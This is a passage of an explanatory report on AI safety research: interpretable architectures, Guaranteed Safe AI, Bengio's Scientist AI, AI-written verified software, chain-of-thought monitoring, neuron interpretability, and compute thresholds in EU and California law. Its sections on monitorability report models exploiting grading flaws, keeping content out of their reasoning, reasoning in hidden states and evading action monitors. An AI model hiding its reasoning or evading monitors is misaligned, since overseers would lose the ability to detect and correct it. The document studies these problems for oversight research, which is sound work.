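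Training would benefit much less. Each training step needs three multiplications of similar size: one to compute a layer's output, one to pass the error back and one to calculate the weight changes. Only the first two can skip the zeros, because the third has to include weights now at zero to determine whether they should become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster. Gao and colleagues think approximations might shorten the third, but they have not shown this.

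A special chip would not remove the penalty either. In a dense matrix circuit, numbers move through a regular grid. A sparse circuit has to match each weight with an input that could be anywhere, and the wiring takes up space that arithmetic circuits could use. Gao and colleagues conclude that these sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency. They suggest building them as study models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, or using them to explain an ordinary model's behaviour on a narrow but important subject such as deception.

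### Predictions made from named concepts

A much cheaper approach keeps the transformer unchanged and changes how the model uses its output. It builds on concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first predict features a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then identify the species from those features. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion weights that works similarly. It uses diffusion to fill in text in blocks of 64 tokens.

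*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling rebuilds the transformer's final list of numbers as a sum of three parts: about 33,700 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself, and a remainder. Each possible token's score is therefore the sum of contributions from these parts. For example, the token "ballot" might score 4.0, with 2.5 from the named concept "state elections", 0.9 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the remainder. A user can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept.

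Guide Labs first had to create the list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the team grouped its 14 million distinct tags into the final list. A smaller model with about 0.6 billion weights then labelled the training text. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on it takes about 6, so labelling added roughly (2 × 0.6)/(6 × 8), or 2.5 per cent, to the computation needed to train the main model, which has 8 billion weights. The main training run took 161,000 hours on A100 chips, which would cost about $320,000 at $2 an hour.

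Steerling scored somewhat lower than most models of its size, but those models had used more computation. The multiples below come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary with the same title as the full report.

| Model | Training computation, compared with Steerling | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
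| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |

LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it scored 10 points higher with about twice the computation. After further training to follow instructions, the gap was 21 points on a different set of tests. But the models also had different training data, so these gaps do not measure how much interpretability lowers scores.

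A better test is to train the same model with and without the concepts. Madsen and colleagues did this at several smaller sizes and concluded that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow, but their fitted curves leave this less certain. In the smallest models, the concepts took up nearly 90 per cent of all weights, which made those models unusually weak and the improvement at larger sizes look steeper. The curves also imply that adding concepts to ordinary token-by-token models lowers the error that no amount of computation can remove, from 1.86 to 1.19, which is hard to believe.

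Steerling's final error was 2.72, while the curve fitted to smaller models predicted 2.61. Under the simpler power law that the team also fitted, this gap corresponds to about a 1.8-fold difference in computation. The design could therefore require almost no extra computation or about twice as much as a standard model, and a twofold requirement would put a developer about three months behind.

The extra development work was a clearer burden. During training, the program hides some tokens and the model learns to restore them. A schedule that hid more tokens as training went on had worked in small trials. In the full run, it left the model with too little text, and the general-knowledge score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Late in training, the named and unnamed concepts also began to carry overlapping information, which the small trials had not revealed. The team's attempts to strengthen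 particular concepts had no effect on about a third of them. Repairing the model took another 150 billion tokens, an eighth of the original run, and raised its general-knowledge score from about 30 to 46. A frontier developer would face the same kind of problem at much greater expense.

The measures of interpretability also need careful reading. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts accounted for 88 per cent of the model's scores, but this includes unnamed concepts. In the "ballot" example, the figure is 85 per cent, of which named concepts supply only 62.5. An AI judge rated how well concepts' names matched the tokens those concepts favour, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. When the team strengthened randomly chosen concepts, the resulting text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing them and 1.06 out of 2 for quality.

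For safety, the bigger limitation is that the underlying transformer is as hard to interpret as before. Steerling can identify "state elections" as a reason for a word, but it can't show why the transformer activated that concept. Most of the concept names are topics, and only about eight concern alignment. A concept may also carry information that its name does not suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A model could therefore pass all these tests and still plan something that none of its named concepts describes.

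### Experts that hold single concepts

Most leading open-weight models already divide their feed-forward layers into experts, so training each expert to do one understandable job would require fewer changes. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, which keeps most neurons in each expert inactive and sends each token to the experts where the fewest would respond. Having fewer active neurons makes unrelated concepts less likely to mix. In tests on chess and ordinary text, MoE-X performed about as well as dense models. Chess is useful for testing interpretability because researchers know the board position and can check whether a neuron tracks a feature of it. The language models were comparable to GPT-2, so the result provides little evidence about larger ones.

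Monet, which researchers in South Korea published in December 2024, uses far more experts. It builds each one from two halves, with 512 versions of each half, so a layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts without storing each one separately. The researchers trained models with up to 4.1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. When they switched off the experts linked to a subject, such as biology, the model lost ability mainly in that subject. This shows that knowledge is easier to locate, but not that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

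Developers may already have some of the benefits of interpretable designs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models mix fewer unrelated functions than dense feed-forward layers do, and that many specialise in narrow language tasks. Developers adopted experts to save computation, so they gained this readability without giving anything up. An interpretable design is much easier to adopt when it also makes the model cheaper.

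### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers would rather check an AI system's plans than read its weights. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework with three components. For an AI that controls a power grid, they might be:

1. A world model, which describes how each action affects the grid and how uncertain those effects are.
2. A safety specification, which states what is acceptable, such as a chance of less than one in a million a year of overloading a line.
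3. A verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model.

If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler, trusted controller takes over. A transformer could produce both the plan and the proof, because the verifier rejects a faulty proof whatever its source. Developers could therefore keep using transformers and the chips they run on. Most of the cost is in building the world model and the specification.

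The main objection is that nobody can write down what safety means in the real world with enough precision. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world, and that nobody has models of people or living things detailed enough to support strong guarantees. A simple bound shows how much this matters. If the proof limits the risk to ε when the world model is adequate, and the model has a probability δ of omitting something important, then

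total risk ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in 100, the proof guarantees only that the risk is at most about one in 100. A better proof would barely lower that bound, because nearly all of it comes from δ, the doubt about the model.

Supporters reply that a specification can rule out particular harms in a limited setting without capturing everything people value. The world model can include several competing theories, and a plan can be accepted only if it is safe under each plausible one. AI could help write the specification and the world model, and outsiders could examine them, whereas today's safety judgements often rest on unwritten assumptions. This reply is convincing for a power grid or a chip, where engineers already use models with known limits. It is much weaker for a general assistant, which can do harm through how people use its answers.

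### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid writing every specification in formal mathematics. His non-profit LawZero, launched in June 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The system's central component is a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for the Predictor's safety.

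Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, which may include their goals and deceptions. Scientist AI would treat a text as evidence. If people online say that a herb cures colds, its training data would record that they said so, and whether the herb works would be a separate question. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 5 per cent probability that it works, and such posts appear 60 per cent of the time when a remedy works and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the posts is

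(0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

The Predictor can thus learn from a claim without repeating it as fact. Training also never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to influence them.

Separate code would carry out any actions, and a guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate their risk. The guardrail would compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the answer. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a system that limits the increase to 1 would withhold the answer.

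Bengio and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They reason that serious harm would take many answers that are wrong in the same direction. In a simplified version, if a disaster took 30 such errors and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 30 would be 10^(−30). The theorem itself assumes that dangerous patterns of error are rare among possible Predictors and that training does not favour them. A shared cause that produces many of these errors together could undermine the argument. The argument does not cover human misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

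The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but they don't give a complete method for it. LawZero, which had about 30 employees in February 2026, has proposed experiments to test the theory's assumptions.

Nobody can yet say how much more computation the Predictor would need. It can use existing chips, but it sometimes averages over several possible explanations, and averaging over 20 would take at least 20 times as much computation as a single prediction. Developers would also have to give up reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its effects on the world. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, though developers might still be able to use some kinds, such as rewarding correct answers to fixed problems.

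Critics argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) suggests using the Predictor to monitor other companies' AI agents and block harmful actions. This would partly avoid the problem, because those companies could keep their own models. The Predictor would still have to understand what the agents were doing, so its capabilities could not lag too far behind theirs.

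### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, began the largest public effort to build a Guaranteed Safe system. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA later cancelled that part and moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says the programme changed direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on using such a gatekeeper had become less likely.

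ARIA cancelled the grant partly because of delay. The grant was worth about $24 million, less than a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run. While ARIA was still choosing who should receive it, commercial models improved so much that the money seemed more useful elsewhere. The same progress made the remaining work easier, since those models can help write proofs.

The programme has moved from making AI systems safe towards using AI to make other systems safe, and it now concentrates on applications whose specifications are easier to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first areas. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said that power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly depend on the internet, which exposes them to cyberattacks, and that verified software could protect them.

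### Proofs about software that AI writes

Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, while testing checks only the inputs someone tries. Consider a loop that reads a list of n items, starting with i = 0 and stopping when i reaches n. To prove that it never reads past the end of a list of any length, one shows that i is between 0 and n before every pass. This is true at the start. The loop reads item i only if i is less than n, so that item exists. Adding 1 to i then leaves it no larger than n, so i is still in range before the next pass.

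Proofs about real programs used to be too expensive for most software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that for CompCert, a verified compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the program. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and took 20 person-years to verify.

AI is well suited to this work because a mistake in a proof does little damage. A small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so the AI can try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Progress has been rapid. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early trial by the verification company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. Galois later argued in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the slowest parts of the work.

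In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. In one example from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs for a library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

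The proof in that example does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still leak a password or do the wrong job. Someone also has to confirm that the stated property is the one users need. Much of the human work therefore moves from writing proofs to choosing and reading specifications.

Checking what an AI produces seems to take much less work than verifying the AI itself. An output such as a software library is fixed, has a defined purpose and is small compared with a frontier model. A specification for a general language model would have to cover every conversation and action, and nobody has one. Checking outputs also doesn't depend on the AI's architecture, so developers can do it without switching designs. But it doesn't cover most of what AI agents do, such as giving advice, negotiating or deciding which program to write.

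### Which costs come from lock-in

Some costs of switching come from lock-in. They would not arise if developers were choosing their first AI design, with no trained transformers, specialised chips or established rivals. Nobody would fall behind by starting on a new design, and developers would have to create tools and a training recipe whichever design they chose. Other costs would remain even then, so lock-in does not explain them.

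| Approach | Costs that exist because of today's designs | Costs that would exist anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Missing kernels and chips built for dense matrices | Dense calculations in training, more complex wiring, work to explain circuits |
| Concept bottlenecks | Adapting the recipe while rivals advance | Creating and labelling concepts, perhaps some extra computation |
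| Single-concept experts | Changes to existing recipes and kernels | Any loss of ability at frontier scale, still unmeasured |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Competition from unverified systems that reach customers sooner | World models and specifications |
| Scientist AI | New data and training methods, and competition from agents trained on results | Extra predictions, limits on reinforcement learning |
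| Proofs about AI-written software | Older code that its authors did not write with proofs in mind | Choosing the right properties |

Most of the training penalty for weight-sparse transformers is not due to lock-in. If one needs 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model, skipping the zero weights would still leave it needing more than 300 times as much. Even if the field had never adopted the transformer, developers would have little reason to use this design for their largest models. World models and specifications would also be just as hard to write.

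Concept bottlenecks are harder to judge, because they use the same chips and much of the same software as other transformers. If they cost twice as much to train, matching a $300 million training run would cost an extra $300 million, plus the cost of redevelopment and higher running costs. Large developers could afford this, but competition discourages them, since they would bear the cost while the public received much of any safety benefit. This would be an obstacle to switching even if the transformer had no head start.

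## Safety methods that depend on the current design

Leaving today's designs could also make AI less safe, because researchers have tailored many safety methods to those designs. A developer that switched would have to rebuild some of these methods and could lose others.

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in May 2026, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. How well the methods used for these would work on models with a different design depends on what changes in the design.

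| Safety method | What it relies on | If recurrent layers replace most attention layers | If reasoning moves from text into hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | The model's answers and actions | Little changes | Testers lose one way to notice a flawed test |
| Training for good behaviour | Scores for outputs, and weights that learn from them | Developers may need new settings | Graders can no longer see the steps |
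| Tools for reading neurons | Feed-forward layers | Little should change | The tools have to explain much more |
| Tools for reading attention | The share each token receives | Recurrent layers need new tools | The tools still show where information moves, but not what it means |
| Reading written reasoning | Long reasoning that passes through text | Most of the value remains | Overseers lose the method |

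Monitoring a model's written reasoning is the most vulnerable of these methods to a design change, because a developer could remove that reasoning while keeping its chips, its data and most of the transformer.

### Why written reasoning is informative

Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour and refer suspicious cases to people. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers.

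*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government and several non-profits, explains why the reasoning text a model writes is worth reading. Inside a transformer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but never back down. In a model with 60 layers, a calculation can therefore pass through at most 60 layers before the model chooses a token, however long the prompt is. The chosen token then enters the bottom layer as a new input, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows a calculation about 60,000 layers long. For a task that needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to use the text as its working memory.

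Models also tend to write out reasoning even when they could do it internally. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from cases where a model needs to write out its reasoning, because training could remove a habit more easily than a limit of the architecture. In both cases people can usually understand the text, since models learn from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary senses. For example, models that exploited a flaw in their grading have often openly stated their plan to do so in their reasoning.

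A harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety. The model may have done the relevant reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful actions need little reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend adding chain-of-thought monitoring to other safety methods.

In hidden-state reasoning designs like Meta's Coconut, the model passes its internal state to the next step instead of a word, so each step still adds depth without the model having to write any text. Each step can also carry far more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. This capacity is part of the appeal for developers, but overseers have to interpret those numbers instead of reading sentences.

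Other recent changes in architecture only slightly weaken the case for relying on written reasoning. Repeating some layers, as GLM-5.4 does, adds less depth than writing a single extra token. Hybrid models can track a long series of swaps without writing them down, but they still cannot send results from the top layer back to the bottom except through text.

### Visibility is already falling

Overseers can lose sight of a model's reasoning even if developers keep the same architecture. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their chains of thought contained, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. This finding has become less reassuring with later models.

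The clearest change came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI reported lower monitorability on its standard tests than for earlier models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such results.

UK AISI tested how much models can do without writing out any reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute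 gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Monitors that see only actions have also become less reliable. In simulations, recent models evaded one such monitor more often than earlier models did. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

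In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without text and how well they can control the text they do write. Some architecture changes and lower prediction error after pretraining improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

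OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how much the architecture contributed to the model's results. But if lower prediction error alone lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, ordinary progress will gradually reduce what overseers can read. Lock-in to the transformer would slow this loss by keeping out designs that need no text at all, but would not prevent it.

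Developers may be able to recover some visibility into a model's reasoning through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of unaltered models on three sets of tests. But training a model to produce text that looks informative may change the text more than the reasoning behind it. Korbak and colleagues warn that direct training on the chain of thought can make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

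### Monitoring hidden reasoning from the inside

Overseers who could no longer read a model's reasoning as text could still examine its internal numbers. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* on models with about 1 billion weights. They asked each question with and without a hint, in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. A monitor then had to detect this reliance using only the version with the hint.

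The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer. It worked whether the model had reasoned in text or in hidden states. Monitors that read written reasoning could match the probe on mathematics, where a borrowed answer often conflicted with the working, but not on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor.

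The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the probe. Ferreira and colleagues trained the models to exploit hints, then trained the probe on labelled examples of the behaviour it had to find. Nobody has such labels for a kind of deception that has not yet appeared, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem they weren't looking for. The models also used only a few hidden steps, while a frontier model's written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

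### How readable ordinary neurons are

Tools for examining a model's internals would be more useful if individual neurons had clear meanings. For years most interpretability researchers thought they did not, because a single neuron could respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the original network.

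Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. A feed-forward neuron changes a token's list of numbers, x, by the rule

x becomes x + a·w

where a is the strength of the neuron's activation and w is a list fixed by training. Many inputs can activate the neuron, but it can only push x along w in one direction or the other. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights responds both to questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Those subjects have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

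Shone and Dunlap tested such interpretations by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across a network and still be readable.

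Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight transformer, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

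Better tools and a different way of counting explain part of that increase. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats these as branches of one function, though a researcher who saw only the first and last might call them unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

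In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions written by AI agents could predict what neurons do in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though distinguishing them from closely related text would be a harder test. When the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

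The team also removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations for each token, which left 320 active neurons per layer and raised the prediction error by 2.9 per cent. A model with 40 such layers would still have 12,800 active neurons per token. With the illustrative scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, and no irreducible error, training with a little over half the computation would also raise the error by 2.9 per cent. The weak activations could therefore still matter for some abilities or for rare behaviour.

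inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Larger models may thus have clearer neurons and still take more work to understand, because each prediction involves more of them.

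### The effect on the case for switching

These results weaken the argument for spending much more computation on a model built to be interpretable. The extra computation that weight-sparse transformers need might be justified if ordinary networks were unreadable, but it is much harder to justify if researchers can describe most neurons in a network that developers already have.

Interpretability methods do not make the internals of a frontier model fully understandable, because describing neurons is easier than explaining how they work together. If an explanation involves 20 neurons, and each description has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Single weights also remain much harder to explain in ordinary models than in weight-sparse ones. An interpretable design could still be worth a modest extra cost.

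So far, neurons have been useful for safety work but have not replaced other tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, in open-weight models, selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. Most of the methods the paper tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead, and testing only the model's answers could miss this.

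Neuron-level tools also seem likely to keep working after moderate changes of architecture. Cammarata reports similar results for the hybrid Kimi K3, which makes sense because hybrids keep the transformer's feed-forward layers, where these neurons are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of this work to apply to the leading laboratories' unpublished designs, but suggests that it might not apply to a fully recurrent architecture.

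A change of design can even make neurons easier to interpret. The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

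### DeepMind's plans after a change of paradigm

Much of Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on current AI methods. Because highly capable AI might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues favour measures that developers can quickly add to existing training and deployment. These include using AI to help people judge outputs, training on cases where models fail, and monitoring models in use. They write that if a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate" and the company would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach.

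DeepMind defines the paradigm so broadly that a smaller change within it could also undermine parts of the plan. Hidden-state reasoning counts as progress within the paradigm, but it would remove the written explanations that the plan lists as one way to make oversight easier. Shah and colleagues also set aside the risk that a model's goals drift as it develops new concepts during use. One of their reasons is that current architectures give up some capacity for step-by-step computation so that training can run in parallel. They expect that reasoning powerful enough to cause such drift may need significant architectural innovation. A developer that made this innovation would bring back the risk while staying within the paradigm as DeepMind defines it.

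### When lock-in helps safety and when it harms it

A stable design helps when a safety method takes a long time to develop and little of it carries over to the next design. Suppose a reliable method takes three years to build. If developers replace the design every two years, the method is never ready in time. If the design lasts eight years, people can use the method for five. If half the work carries over, rebuilding the method for each later design takes only 18 months, which leaves six months of use even when designs last two years. AI agents that help researchers rebuild their tools, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, also shorten this work and so make stability less valuable.

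When many developers use similar feed-forward layers, all of them can use the same tool for reading neurons, and researchers can test it on open models before anyone relies on it for closed ones.

Lock-in harms safety if safety methods stop working on more advanced models while the design stays in place. A developer could then have a transformer that does most of its dangerous reasoning without text and has too many neurons to follow, with no affordable alternative. The harm would be greatest if a more readable design had existed for years but nobody had paid to test it at scale.

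Current technical lock-in protects some safety methods much better than others. Developers have kept learned weights and large matrix products, which helps keep tools for interpreting neurons usable. But they could switch from written to hidden-state reasoning on the chips they already own, so lock-in does little to protect safety methods that rely on written reasoning.

Developers would have to protect written reasoning deliberately. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, consider this before adopting an architecture that would make monitoring harder, and record the decision when they release the model. The researchers would allow exceptions, because some ways of training a model's reasoning directly might improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss of visibility.

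## Laws, public funding and the choice of designs

Voluntary steps like those Korbak and colleagues suggest leave the choice of design to developers. Governments can influence that choice through the models they regulate and the research they fund. The AI laws of the European Union and California both use the amount of training computation to identify risky models. This works well only while the most capable models are also those trained with the most computation.

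### Two laws that count operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls into this group, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

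California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks.

At about six operations per weight and token, training Olmo Hybrid took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the EU threshold. If MiniMax pretrained M3, which uses about 23 billion weights per token, on as much text as M2, the total would be

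6 × (23 × 10^9) × (29.2 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24

before counting attention and later training. On that assumption, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026 would fall well below both thresholds. Its developer would have no frontier duties in California, and none of the systemic-risk duties in Europe unless the Commission designated the model individually.

### What happens when a design needs less computation

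Each architecture has its own scaling law, so a threshold set as a number of operations corresponds to a different level of ability for each design. Even gradual progress raises that level. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that needed 10^25 operations can be matched with 10^24 about 27 months later. A change of architecture can have a larger effect. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 352-fold gain, a transformer would need about 3 × 10^22 operations to match an LSTM trained with 10^25.

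Thresholds therefore give efficient designs a small advantage, since their developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer legal duties. They put interpretable designs that need extra computation at a disadvantage. A weight-sparse transformer that needs a hundred times the computation would cross the EU threshold when it was only as capable as an ordinary model trained with 10^23 operations. Its developer could ask for an exemption, but the Act allows these only in exceptional cases. The effect is much smaller for concept bottlenecks, which need at most about twice the computation.

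Developers can also make a model more capable after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it if it computes for longer before answering. Regulators could count that computation too, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. Older models also eventually stop improving with extra computation unless researchers find ways to use it.

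Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, creates another gap. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the small model may inherit the large one's risks while staying below the threshold. The Commission treats a distilled version as part of the original model if the original developer made it, but not if another company did. Meyers and his colleagues, who wrote the paper for a think tank project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, also warn that parts of the Act could lock in particular technologies. They suggest the number of users as a more neutral test. This test would treat all architectures alike, but regulators would learn the number only after a model's release.

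### Hooker's critique and the defenders' reply

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk was changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the weights. Techniques applied after training could improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. Hooker also expected the next large gain in efficiency to need an entirely different architecture, which could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

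Hooker recommended replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, along with a risk index that combines several measures. The percentile alone would not solve the problem of new designs, because an unusually efficient model would still rank low if regulators ranked models by computation. An index that included measured abilities could catch such a model, but only after someone had trained and tested it.

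In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker's critique lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They argued that computation should serve as an "initial filter" for selecting which models regulators examine, while evaluations should determine which safeguards a model needs. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer cannot easily evade the filter, because using less computation with the same methods produces a weaker model.

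The qualification "with the same methods" does not answer Hooker's point about architecture. Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds would become less useful if another paradigm replaced deep learning, but they expect any such shift to be gradual. The spread of hybrids is consistent with this expectation, since their measured gains have been modest. However, if a threshold wrongly excludes a model, that model does not undergo the evaluations that would reveal the mistake.

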